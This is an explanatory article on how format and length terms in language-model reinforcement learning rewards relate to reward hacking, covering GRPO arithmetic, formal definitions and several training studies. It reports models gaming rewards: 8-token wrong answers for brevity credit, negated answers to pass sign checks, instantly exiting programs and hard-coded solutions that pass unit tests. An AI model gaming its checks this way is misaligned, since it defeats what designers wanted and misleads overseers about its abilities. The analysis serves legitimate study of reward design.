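# Format Rewards, Length Penalties and Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning of Language Models

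## How rewards are built and what counts as reward hacking

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a scoring rule turns the result into a number called the reward, and the training procedure changes the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a large corpus and, usually, to imitate sample answers to instructions. Because it needs only a judgment of what the model wrote, not a worked example to imitate, it suits tasks where checking an answer is easier than demonstrating one, such as mathematics problems with known results or programs with tests.

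When training language models with reinforcement learning, developers often add other terms to the reward for correctness, such as a bonus for putting the answer between required tags or a deduction for length. Researchers disagree about whether they should. Some argue that the reward should check only the answer, because each added term gives the model something new to exploit. Others argue that rewarding only correctness leaves gaps that explicit terms must close. A third group thinks how the terms are combined matters more than whether they are included. All three groups cite "reward hacking" in their arguments, but they do not always mean the same thing by it.

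### The training loop

One round of training starts with a batch of prompts. The model writes several responses to each, choosing each token (a word or piece of a word) at random according to the probabilities it assigns. A scoring function gives each response a reward. An optimiser then adjusts the model's parameters to make the tokens in higher-reward responses more probable and those in lower-reward responses less probable. The next round starts with the updated model. Researchers call the model in this role a policy, meaning a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next token given the text so far.

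In one such run, described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero for 10,400 steps. At every step it sampled 16 responses to each of 32 questions, for a total of about 5.3 million scored responses. The model's average single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

Training produces too many answers for people to mark, so a verifier, which is a program or model, decides whether each answer is correct. For mathematics, DeepSeek required the final answer in a fixed place, such as inside a box, so that a rule could compare it with the known result. For competition programming, a compiler ran the code against prepared test cases. Where no exact check exists, developers use a learned judge, a model trained or prompted to score answers. DeepSeek did not use learned judges for its reasoning tasks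 because it had seen models hack them in large-scale training.

An outcome reward depends only on the verifier's result. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) writes it as zero at every token before the last and the score of the whole response at the last token. This reward doesn't show which lines of a derivation were sound, so a response with one slip in its final line gets the same zero as nonsense.

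### Adding format and length terms

A shaping term is any hand-designed addition to the outcome reward. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, a survey of the field, list response length, format, style, readability and step-by-step progress among the properties that developers have tried to shape. With one term for format and one for length, a typical reward looks like this:

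$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + w_f\,R_{\text{format}} - w_\ell\,L$$

Here $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 if the verifier accepts the answer and 0 otherwise, $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the response has the required tags and 0 otherwise, and $L$ is the length in thousands of tokens. The designer chooses the weights. Take $w_f = 0.5$ and $w_\ell = 0.1$, and three invented responses to the same problem:

| Response | Outcome | Format | Length | Total |
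|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, tags present, 12,000 tokens | 1 | +0.5 | −1.2 | 0.30 |
| Wrong, tags present, 500 tokens | 0 | +0.5 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Correct, tags missing, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.90 |

The wrong answer outscores the long correct one. Halve the length weight and the totals become 0.90, 0.475 and 0.95, so that both correct answers come out ahead again. The responses are the same; only a number in a configuration file has changed. (The example also assumes that the verifier can find the answer in the response without tags. If it cannot, that response gets no outcome credit either, which means that even a pure outcome reward enforces some format.)

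An additive reward sums separate terms, so a response can earn credit for its format even if its answer is wrong. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reward was additive, with an accuracy reward and a format reward at equal weight, although the introduction to *DeepSeek-R1* describes the signal as based solely on the correctness of final answers. A gated reward adds shaping terms, such as the format reward, only when the answer is correct. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends gated rewards for search agents.

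### How GRPO turns rewards into updates

Whether a raw reward of 0.45 is good or bad depends on what it is compared with. Proximal Policy Optimization, an older and widely used method, trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which drops that network and compares each response's reward with those of the other responses sampled for the same prompt. GRPO was used to train DeepSeek-R1 and in most of the experiments on format and length rewards.

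For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Under an outcome reward every token in the response receives this same advantage. Leaving out two safeguards, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, write the quantity that training then maximises as

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\,A_i\right]$$

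The fraction is the probability of response $y_i$ to prompt $x$ under the updated model, divided by its probability under the model that generated it. Raising the updated model's probability increases the objective when $A_i$ is positive and decreases it when $A_i$ is negative. The two safeguards are a clip, which limits how much one update can gain from a large change in probability, and a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

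Suppose a model gives eight responses to a problem and two are correct. An outcome reward gives two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25. The variance is $(2 \times 0.75^2 + 6 \times 0.25^2)/8 = 0.1875$, so the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct response gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 = 1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25/0.433 = -0.58$. (The variance here is divided by the group size, as *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) does; dividing by seven instead gives advantages of 1.62 and −0.54.) If only one of the eight were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so a correct response gets a larger advantage when fewer responses in its group are correct.

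If all eight responses are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that the model then learns nothing from the problem. The same happens when all eight are right. In any group, all the correct responses share one advantage, so according to *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO does not favor any particular way of spreading probability among them. GRPO reinforces a correct answer of 12,000 tokens as much as one of 1,000, which is one reason developers add a length penalty.

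A shaping term's weight is a poor guide to its influence on training, at least in such tied groups, where the outcome reward does not vary. If all eight responses are wrong, four have the required tags, and the tags earn a bonus $w$, then the mean and standard deviation are both $w/2$. The four tagged responses get an advantage of +1 and the others −1, whatever the size of $w$. A bonus of 0.01 therefore has the same effect as a bonus of 1, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to the denominator. A length penalty is rescaled in the same way in a group where every answer is correct, and it alone determines which responses the update favours. Dr.GRPO, a variant that omits the division by the standard deviation, gives advantages of $\pm w/2$ in the tag example, so a small bonus has a small effect.

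### Proxy reward, true objective and hackability

The optimiser maximises a proxy reward, which is a number that a program computes. The designers' true objective is a model that solves problems, perhaps briefly and legibly. The standard example of the gap between the two comes from a boat-racing video game in which an agent circled to collect bonus items and never finished the race.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. (The NeurIPS conference published the paper as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*.) Write $J(\pi)$ for the average reward that a policy $\pi$ obtains. A proxy and a true reward are hackable, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

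$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable if there are two policies, $\pi$ and $\pi'$, such that moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy can still score two policies equally when their true rewards differ.

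Their small example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable as long as the robot's policy is just a choice of which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. Leaving things out of a reward is sometimes harmless, but it is hard to tell when by inspection.

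Their main theorem shows that unhackable pairs of rewards are very rare when the set of policies is rich enough. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy in the set the same value, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all the policies identically. If the set contains an open set of policies, then any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on it are equivalent. Containing an open set means roughly that, around some policy in the set, every slightly different policy also belongs to it. The theorem assumes that there are finitely many states and actions, that every state is reachable, and that the reward depends only on the current state and action. It applies to the set of all stochastic policies, and still applies if the set is restricted to policies that score close to the best on the proxy or to policies that are almost deterministic.

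A small length bonus can favor a less accurate policy even when no wrong response can outscore a correct one. This happens because policies are compared on average reward, so a small, easy gain on many responses can outweigh a loss on a few. Suppose the true objective is correct answers alone, but the proxy reward gives 1 for a correct answer and adds 0.1 for any short response, right or wrong. On 100 problems, a policy that solves 96 with only long responses averages 0.96, while one that solves 90 with only short responses averages 0.90 + 0.10 = 1.00. The second policy has the higher proxy reward despite six fewer correct answers. Cutting the bonus to 0.01 reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, since a policy that switches from long to short responses still gains reward if its accuracy falls by less than one percentage point.

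The result is milder for finite sets of policies. Skalse and colleagues prove that if at least two policies in such a set behave differently, every reward has a non-trivial, non-equivalent, unhackable partner. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that the proof needs one more condition: the policies, each described by how often it takes each action in each state, must not all lie on a single line. The paper rightly treats this as a minor oversight. In *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, a plain-language summary on the Alignment Forum, Skalse doubts that the finite-set result is of much use, since the unhackable partner is essentially a slightly perturbed copy of the original reward.

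A language model that samples its tokens gives every token some probability, and the set of all such policies is open, so the theorem applies to it. But a real network can express only the policies that its parameters allow, and the theorem does not cover infinite sets that contain no open subset. Skalse and colleagues give one such set that admits an unhackable pair and another where their candidate fails. For language models, the theorem is therefore best taken as a strong reason for suspicion, and that suspicion applies to outcome rewards as well as shaping terms. An outcome reward is itself a proxy, since it rewards whatever the verifier accepts, and Skalse and colleagues explicitly reject the intuition that leaving terms out of a reward will usually make it safe. Yang and colleagues may still be right that each shaping term gives the model something new to exploit and that sparse rewards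 are harder to hack, but that is a claim about likelihood and has to be tested by experiment.

Skalse and colleagues note that "*hackability* is far from a guarantee of hacking", citing experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) in which optimising hand-built proxies led to hacking in five of nine settings. In the example of the 100 problems, the best policy under the proxy solves every problem briefly, and it is also one of the best policies under the true objective. Whether training reaches that policy or settles for short wrong answers depends on what the model can do and on which behaviour appears first in training.

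Other definitions therefore look at where optimisation ends up. Li and colleagues define multi-reward hacking as occurring when every policy that maximises the combined reward does worse on the true reward than some alternative. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), start with a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, and define reward hacking as occurring when a policy optimised for that proxy gets a lower true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than Skalse and colleagues'. Suppose a model starts at 40% accuracy and reaches 60% under a length penalty, but would have reached 70% without one. If accuracy is the true reward and the starting model is the base policy, this is not reward hacking under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, though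 many people would still say that the penalty had done damage. The definitions share the idea of an event during training in which the reward being optimised goes up while what the designers wanted gets worse.

### Three things that look alike in an accuracy score

Li and colleagues give examples of models exploiting shaping terms. They trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with one reward for correctness and another for staying under 200 tokens, and asked it for the remainder when $46^{925}$ is divided by 21. The version trained on correctness alone worked through the problem in 205 tokens and got the right answer, 4. The version trained on the sum of both rewards answered 1, incorrectly, in 8 tokens. Under the summed reward, each reply earns one point, the first for correctness and the second for brevity, but the second kind is far easier to produce. In other runs, models negated their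 final answers to pass a check on the sign, or wrote programs that exited at once to collect a reward for speed. The incentive for each of these behaviors came from the added brevity, sign or speed term and disappears without it.

A model can also exploit the correctness check by getting the verifier to accept a wrong answer. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites the example of language models that write trivial or hard-coded solutions, which pass the unit tests without solving the general problem. The outcome reward reinforces this behaviour, so removing every format and length term from the reward would not change the incentive.

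A model can also lose accuracy without exploiting its reward. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, so for the later DeepSeek-R1 the company added a reward equal to the proportion of words in the target language. Its tests showed a slight drop in performance, even though the model was doing what the reward was meant to encourage. DeepSeek accepted the drop because people found the output easier to read, and if the true objective includes readability, the change may even have been an improvement. A length penalty can have a similar effect when the model still reasons through each problem, but more briefly, and gets some of the hard ones wrong. This differs from an 8-token guess only by degree, but the extreme cases are easy to tell apart by reading the responses.

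The scores alone do not tell them apart:

| What happened | Shaping-term score | Verifier's score | Independent check of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit of a shaping term | Rises | Falls, or rises less than it could | Agrees with the verifier |
| Exploit of the correctness check | No fixed pattern | Rises | Falls or stalls |
| Accuracy loss without an exploit | Usually rises | Falls, or rises less than it could | Agrees with the verifier |

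Many studies of format and length rewards measure only accuracy, often alongside response length. These measurements can't distinguish a length bonus that the model exploits from one that lowers accuracy without being exploited. Detecting an exploited verifier requires checking the answers by other means. A fall in accuracy after a shaping term is added is evidence that the term hurt performance, but it is not by itself evidence of hacking, though papers on all sides sometimes present it that way.

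*H$^2$R* (2026), a study of rewards for mathematical reasoning, is an exception because it reports a separate hacking rate. It gave credit for intermediate steps as well as for the answer, and counted an incorrect response as hacking if its step score was at least 3, where 4 earned full credit. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the hacking rate was 0% when step credit depended strictly on a correct answer, 18.7% when that condition was softened, and 34.2% without it. Accuracy in the same three settings was 45.65%, 41.30% and 39.13%. The hacking rate measures how often a wrong answer scores well on its steps, so it can include responses in which the model gets most of the steps right and makes a genuine mistake at the end.

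## The case for rewarding only the correct answer

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open-Reasoner-Zero* that rewarding only the correct answer is "not only sufficient but optimal", because a minimal design "leaves no room for potential reward hacking". They set out to reproduce DeepSeek-R1-Zero openly, starting from Qwen2.5 base models, which had learned to predict text but had not been trained to follow instructions. A response received a reward of 1 if the text between its answer tags matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek had also rewarded the use of the required tags, but Hu and colleagues gave no separate reward for tags or for length.

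### What Open-Reasoner-Zero found

With a reward only for correct answers, the 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1% on the 2024 AIME, against 47.0% for the model that DeepSeek had trained from the same base. It also scored slightly higher on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems (92.2% to 91.6%), and on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions (55.5% to 55.0%). Hu and colleagues say it needed a tenth of the training steps. These results show that a model can reach this level without a format reward. They can't show that dropping the format reward helped, because the AIME margin is a third of a question on a 30-question exam and the two projects also differed in training algorithm and data.

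Hu and colleagues tracked the percentage of responses that followed the required format. To their surprise, the base model often followed it before any reinforcement learning, and the percentage rose quickly in the early training steps without a format bonus. They conclude that teaching the format is simple and needs no reward engineering.

Two features of the set-up made the format easy to learn. First, the prompt described the tags, repeated the instruction about the answer tags, and ended with the opening tag of the reasoning section. Second, the scoring program checked only the text between the answer tags, so a correct answer outside them earned zero. The reward for correct answers therefore encouraged the model to use the answer tags without a separate bonus.

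The evidence for the claim about hacking is much weaker. Hu and colleagues write that "preliminary experiments" showed that complicated reward functions were unnecessary and could make hacking possible, but they give no numbers and don't say which rewards they tried or what the models did. Their published ablations (runs that change one ingredient at a time) vary the advantage estimator, the amount and language of the data, and the sampling settings, among other things. None adds a format or length term. The closest ablation tests a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model, and training went best without the penalty. This gives some support for leaving out extra terms, though a drift penalty differs from a format reward.

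The claim has been repeated more widely than its evidence justifies. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to replicate DeepSeek's model, warns that format rewards may encourage reward hacking, and cites *Open-Reasoner-Zero* as one of two sources for this.

### Why rStar2-Agent refused to penalise errors

In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model at Microsoft Research to solve mathematics problems by writing Python code, running it and reading the output before continuing. They kept to an answer-only reward, even though a response that reaches the right answer after several failed programs then earns as much as one whose code ran the first time. In ordinary GRPO training, the share of failed tool calls within correct responses fell at first and then levelled off, at around 15% for one base model and 10% for another.

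A developer could respond by giving credit for each good step, or by deducting something for each failed call. Shang and colleagues rejected both. Such terms need careful tuning or a separate reward model, they argue, and are prone to reward hacking. They add that early in training, while the model still reasons poorly, these terms can hinder exploration. It is easy to see how that could happen. A model that has barely learned to write working code loses reward almost every time it tries, and the cheapest way to avoid the deduction is to stop writing code. Shang and colleagues do not demonstrate this, however. Their ablation compares their method with plain GRPO and with a model trained without tools, and neither had an error penalty. (They reduced the errors by filtering which correct responses the model learned from, leaving the reward alone.)

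They do describe one hand-written rule that backfired. They tried making their filter less likely to keep correct responses that contained repeated phrases, and both the model's reasoning scores and its average response length suffered. In some of the responses the rule had marked down, the model had made two similar tool calls with different inputs to check a result, which the rule did not distinguish from padding. From this and similar failures they conclude that elaborate scoring rules can "penalize useful behaviors", although they present this as practical experience and not as proof that the methods never work.

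Developers often add a repetition rule to fix a problem caused by another shaping term. *Gazal-R1* (2025), a report on a medical reasoning model, says the model began to repeat phrases to earn a reward based on length. The developers then penalized repeated three-word sequences, the same kind of rule that had flagged legitimate checking in the rStar2-Agent experiment. In *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026), a format reward worth as much as a correct answer required at least 100 characters in the reasoning section, because otherwise the model could earn it while writing almost nothing there. That requirement was a precaution, and *Gazal-R1* does not quantify the repetition it describes. Still, the pattern is a good argument for rewarding only the correct answer, because a shaping term can create a loophole, and the rule added to close it introduces errors of its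 own.

### DeepSeek's argument is about judges

Supporters of rewarding only the correct answer often cite DeepSeek's decision not to use learned judges for reasoning tasks. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that such judges can be hacked, and that retraining them takes computing power and complicates the whole process. DeepSeek did use a learned judge of helpfulness for general questions and saw hacking there, as the judge's scores kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a competitive programming site, declined. It therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps of its final training stage.

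Pan and colleagues think this weakness is inherent in reward models. A reward model scores only the surface of a text and can't verify the reasoning behind it, so training can always push a model toward answers that appear correct but aren't.

This is a strong argument against learned judges, but it has little bearing on how many terms a reward should have. A rule that checks for a pair of tags has no learned biases to exploit. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes a Microsoft model whose developers avoided neural reward models for fear of hacking, but used fixed rules to adjust the reward for length, broken tags and repetition. DeepSeek-R1-Zero itself had a format reward. Accepting DeepSeek's reasoning is therefore consistent with adding shaping terms, provided that a simple program computes them.

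### More terms, more surfaces

Yang and colleagues give the most general reason to treat each added reward term as something a model could exploit, which is that sparse rewards "offer fewer degrees of freedom". Under a 0/1 reward, the only way to raise the score is to give an answer the verifier accepts. Bonuses for tags and brevity add two more ways, neither of which requires solving the problem.

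They also say sparse rewards leave room for solutions nobody foresaw. Their example is "Move 37", a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo, which they attribute to a reward that did not prescribe how to play. By contrast, a reward for looking rigorous may teach a language model to insert transition words and logical markers without any real reasoning.

Yang and colleagues still recommend developing shaping terms, alongside protections against reward hacking. They warn that an outcome reward gives a weaker learning signal and can produce a model that reaches correct answers for the wrong reasons.

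### The argument in four premises

Put together, the case runs as follows:

1. Every reward term is a proxy for what the designers want, so a model can satisfy the term without doing what they want.
2. A model learns to satisfy an easy term before it learns to solve hard problems.
3. Training on correct answers alone produces the behaviour that the term was supposed to encourage.
4. As models, data and training runs grow, designers' hints become unnecessary.

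If all four hold, a shaping term carries a risk and brings no benefit. "Minimal human priors" would be a fair summary of this view, though its holders don't use it as a slogan. *DeepSeek-R1* uses the phrase "independent of human priors" to describe letting the model explore without first imitating human-written solutions, not to comment on format or length terms.

**Every term is a proxy.** This premise is conceptual. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains that it holds so widely because designers write a reward with certain situations in mind, and the system is later used in others. The paper proposes treating a reward function as an observation about what the designer wants, interpreted in the context in which it was written. Refuting the premise for a given task would require showing that the reward and the goal are the same thing, which may be true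 of a board game but is rarely true of a language model.

"No room" is too strong, because the premise also applies to the outcome reward, as the theorem of Skalse and colleagues implies. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of shortcuts on science benchmarks, suggests how a model might exploit that reward. When only the final answer counts, guessing an answer and then checking it always beats giving up, and the reward does not distinguish an answer that the model derived from one that it found by searching. The study offers this as a conjecture that would need a controlled training experiment to test, but the incentive it describes exists without any shaping term. The outcome reward also depends heavily on the checker. Hu and colleagues removed multiple-choice and proof problems from their data because their scoring rule could not evaluate them reliably.

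The argument for one reward term over three therefore depends on Yang and colleagues' empirical claim that each added term makes hacking more likely. That claim isn't true in every case. In Skalse and colleagues' cleaning robot example, adding the bedroom to a reward that covered only the attic made the reward unhackable. For language models, the claim would fail if an independent check of the responses found less hacking in runs with an added term than in otherwise identical runs without it.

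**The model learns the easy reward term first.** This premise is empirical, and GRPO's arithmetic gives a good reason to expect it. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of its attempts and uses the required tags in half of them. With eight responses per group, only 34% of groups contain a correct answer ($1 - 0.95^8$), while more than 99% contain both tagged and untagged responses. In nearly all of the other 66% of groups, a format bonus alone decides which responses the update favours.

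Learning the format first may do no lasting harm, though. Once every response has the tags, the bonus has no effect on the advantages unless the model starts dropping the tags again. A model can reach that point quickly; in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025), early formatting faults such as stacked answer boxes disappeared after 15 training steps. A reward that keeps growing with length has no such stopping point, which may be why the model in *Gazal-R1* went on to pad its answers. So the premise is a stronger reason to worry about open-ended rewards than about a yes-or-no check.

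A run in which accuracy improved before the model learned the easy reward term would refute the premise. To show that the order matters, a critic of reward shaping also has to compare final accuracy with and without that term. JustRL makes this kind of comparison for a length penalty, and SimpleRL-Zoo does so for a format reward.

The evidence is mixed on the premise that the desired behaviour emerges without its own reward. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* supports the premise for tags. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* also supports it, since formatting faults disappeared just as fast in the model trained on correctness as in the one trained on format and length. But in both papers the faults could interfere with the answer check, so the outcome reward already gave the model an incentive to fix them.

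Rewarding only the correct answer works badly for behaviours that don't affect whether the answer passes the check. In rStar2-Agent's training, failed tool calls stopped declining while they were still common, because a correct answer earned full reward despite them. In DeepSeek's test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the reasoning mixed languages more and more during training, and its language stayed consistent only when the company added a reward for that.

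These two wanted behaviours failed to appear under an outcome reward, and either one is enough to refute the premise as a general claim. A narrower version still holds, which is that an outcome reward teaches whatever the verifier needs to accept the answer. This is a reason to drop a bonus for answer tags, but not to expect brevity, readability or tidy code. Shang and colleagues in effect accept this, since they kept the answer-only reward but dealt with the tool errors by other means.

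Hu and colleagues argue that scale makes hints unnecessary, an idea they take from Richard Sutton's 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson". They interpret the essay to mean that, in the long run, methods that keep improving with more computation and data matter more than clever design choices. Their results fit this view. With the same recipe, the score on MATH500 rose from 31.0% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 58.0%, 81.4% and 92.2% for the models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters. More training data also helped.

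These results show that the minimal recipe scales, but no run at any size included a shaping term, so they don't establish whether such a term becomes less useful as models get larger. Testing the premise that it does would mean training models of several sizes with and without the same term. If the term helped the largest models as much as the smallest, the premise would be wrong.

Longer training with only a correctness reward can also stop helping. rStar2-Agent reached its best accuracy at step 510 and then collapsed with further training. Shang and colleagues tried several fixes, including sampling more randomly and allowing longer responses and more rounds of tool use, but none worked. They suspect that the model had reached the limit of what it learned before reinforcement learning began, in which case a shaping term might not have helped either.

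## The case for explicit format and length terms

Supporters of shaping terms begin with what an outcome reward leaves out. Two correct answers earn the same reward even if one is short and in plain English while the other is long and drifts between two languages. If the designers want the first kind, nothing in the reward reflects it, so the result depends on the model's habits before training and on chance. Readable reasoning, a consistent language, valid tool calls and a bounded cost per answer all fall into this gap. (Where a learned judge scores the answers, training can even favour longer responses.)

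In older work on reinforcement learning, shaping meant adding rewards that helped a system learn faster without changing its goal. On this view, a shaping term for language or length often adds to the goal itself. When it does, the fact that a model can reach the same accuracy without the term is not an argument against using it, because the designers did not add it to raise accuracy.

### DeepSeek's format and language rewards

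DeepSeek used a format reward to make DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning easier to examine rather than to improve accuracy. The reward encouraged the model to put its reasoning between a pair of tags, which, according to *DeepSeek-R1*, makes it easier to interpret and analyse later. The company deliberately did not reward any particular way of reasoning, so it shared some of the minimalists' caution.

Hu and colleagues found that a model learns to use answer tags without a bonus, but their verifier read the answer from between those tags. DeepSeek's format reward instead rewarded the model for putting its reasoning between tags. For mathematics, DeepSeek's verifier needed only the final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, so the accuracy reward gave the model no direct reason to tag its reasoning.

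DeepSeek added a language reward, the share of target-language words in the reasoning, directly to DeepSeek-R1's final reward for both reasoning problems and general questions. The company accepted a slight drop in performance as a result. In its test on a 7-billion-parameter model, the drop appeared only on the coding benchmark, and the mathematics score was comparable with and without the reward. The effect on the full-sized DeepSeek-R1's performance is unknown because DeepSeek ran this test on only one small model.

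If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, a model that raises its share of target-language words from 80% to 100% gains 0.2 per response, enough to offset a 20-point fall in accuracy. The actual fall was far smaller, so the model could apparently keep to one language and still solve nearly as many problems, as defenders of such terms would expect when the two aims are mostly compatible.

### A penalty for malformed tool calls

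The need for explicit terms is easier to see when a model acts as an agent, calling outside programs over many steps. *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces Agent World Model, a pipeline that generates simulated applications such as shops and travel services, each with a database and an average of 35 tools. Wang, Xu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters on tasks in these applications. A learned judge, aided by a program that compared the database before and after each attempt, gave a reward of 1 for a completed task, 0.1 for a partly completed one and 0 otherwise.

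Wang and colleagues argue that outcome rewards have worked for mathematics but may not be enough to regulate tool use. They therefore check the format at every step. An attempt fails the check if, for example, the model gives no reasoning, calls a tool that does not exist, supplies arguments that do not match the tool's specification, or does anything before requesting the list of tools. The first failure ends the attempt with a reward of −1. If the server breaks down, the attempt ends with a reward of 0, so the model is not penalized for a fault it did not cause.

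With this term, format errors soon fell to a low level. Without it, more than 20% of steps or attempts still had format errors after 50 training steps, and the share of tasks completed levelled off below 40%. The term also cut the average time per attempt by about 27%. Wang and colleagues do not test the −1 reward separately from the early termination, so how much each contributed is unclear. Stopping a broken attempt early would save time even without the penalty.

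The penalty might help because of how GRPO computes advantages. Between 24% and 28% of the training tasks, depending on the model, never had a successful attempt. If all 16 attempts at a task score 0, the model learns nothing from the outcome reward. But if 4 of the 16 contain a malformed call and score −1, those four get an advantage of −1.73 and the other twelve get +0.58, so the model learns to use the tools correctly on a task that it can't yet complete. The update also reinforces twelve failed attempts, which is a fair objection to the penalty.

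Shang and colleagues feared that a penalty for tool errors would hinder exploration, and a model could avoid such a penalty by not using tools. Agent World Model prevents this by treating an attempt as malformed if the model never requests the list of tools. But sometimes declining to use a tool is the right response. On BFCLv3, a benchmark of tool calling, training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's overall score from 53.83 to 65.94 but lowered its score on the hallucination tests from 76.42 to 70.80. Wang and colleagues think this drop probably occurred because their format reward always encourages tool use and penalises refusals. The evidence for this is thin, because the 4-billion-parameter model's hallucination score barely moved and the 14-billion-parameter model's rose slightly. The training tasks also included no cases that called for a refusal, which could explain the drop by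 itself.

### A composite reward for medical questions

In some fields, users need the reasoning as well as the answer. A doctor who consults a model about a diagnosis has little use for only the letter of a multiple-choice answer. Bin Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, describe two ways models trained on medical multiple-choice questions avoid showing proper reasoning. The models may state the answer in the reasoning section without arguing for it, or write the reasoning before that section begins, against the instructions.

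Their reward subtracts a penalty for each:

$$R = 1.0\,R_{\text{binary}} - 0.5\,P_{\text{answer}} - 0.3\,P_{\text{structural}}$$

$R_{\text{binary}}$ is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The published formula gives no value for a correct answer in the wrong format. To compute $P_{\text{answer}}$, a small language model turns the reasoning section into a vector and compares it with vectors for stock phrases such as "the correct answer is". If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, it becomes the penalty. $P_{\text{structural}}$ is a fixed deduction for too many words before the reasoning section.

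Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 medical licensing exam questions from MedQA. They tested the models on 200 MedQA questions and 200 health questions from another benchmark, MMLU-Pro. The table compares each model with a version trained without the penalties. The hacking rate is the share of responses that show either behaviour.

| Model | Test | Hacking rate, without → with penalties | Accuracy, without → with penalties |
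|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | MedQA | 0.23 → 0.05 | 0.34 → 0.40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU-Pro health | 0.45 → 0.20 | 0.19 → 0.19 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | MedQA | 0.11 → 0.06 | 0.41 → 0.42 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | MMLU-Pro health | 0.32 → 0.36 | 0.20 → 0.15 |

The results for Qwen are encouraging because the hacking rate fell on both tests and accuracy did not drop. Llama's hacking rate changed only slightly and in opposite directions on the two tests, by 10 responses out of 200 on one and 8 on the other. Before any of this training, its rate on MedQA was only 0.03, so the penalties removed part of a problem that the training had introduced.

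A larger problem is that Bin Tarek and Beheshti measured hacking with the same phrase matching and word count that set the penalties. A model could probably lower both its similarity to the stock phrases and its measured hacking rate by padding the reasoning section with irrelevant text. In a further test with different thresholds, the share of responses that broke the structural rule fell from 13% to 2% with the penalties, while at most 1% of responses gave premature answers even without them. Most of the measured gain in that test therefore came from putting the reasoning in the right place, and there is little evidence from it that the penalty for premature answers improved the reasoning.

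In a survey with 15 participants, people preferred the penalised Llama model's responses to the original Llama model's. The original had none of the extra training, so the survey can't isolate the effect of the penalties.

### Extra rewards that cannot change the best answer

In theory, one kind of shaping term is safe in a precise sense. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) describes it and traces well-known failures of shaping to other kinds of reward. In the usual example, designers rewarded an agent learning to ride a bicycle for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in a loop and collect that reward forever.

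Their remedy is to pay for progress and charge the same amount for losing it. The designer assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$ that the system can be in. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns an extra reward of

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. With no discounting ($\gamma = 1$), a loop that returns to its starting state earns exactly zero.

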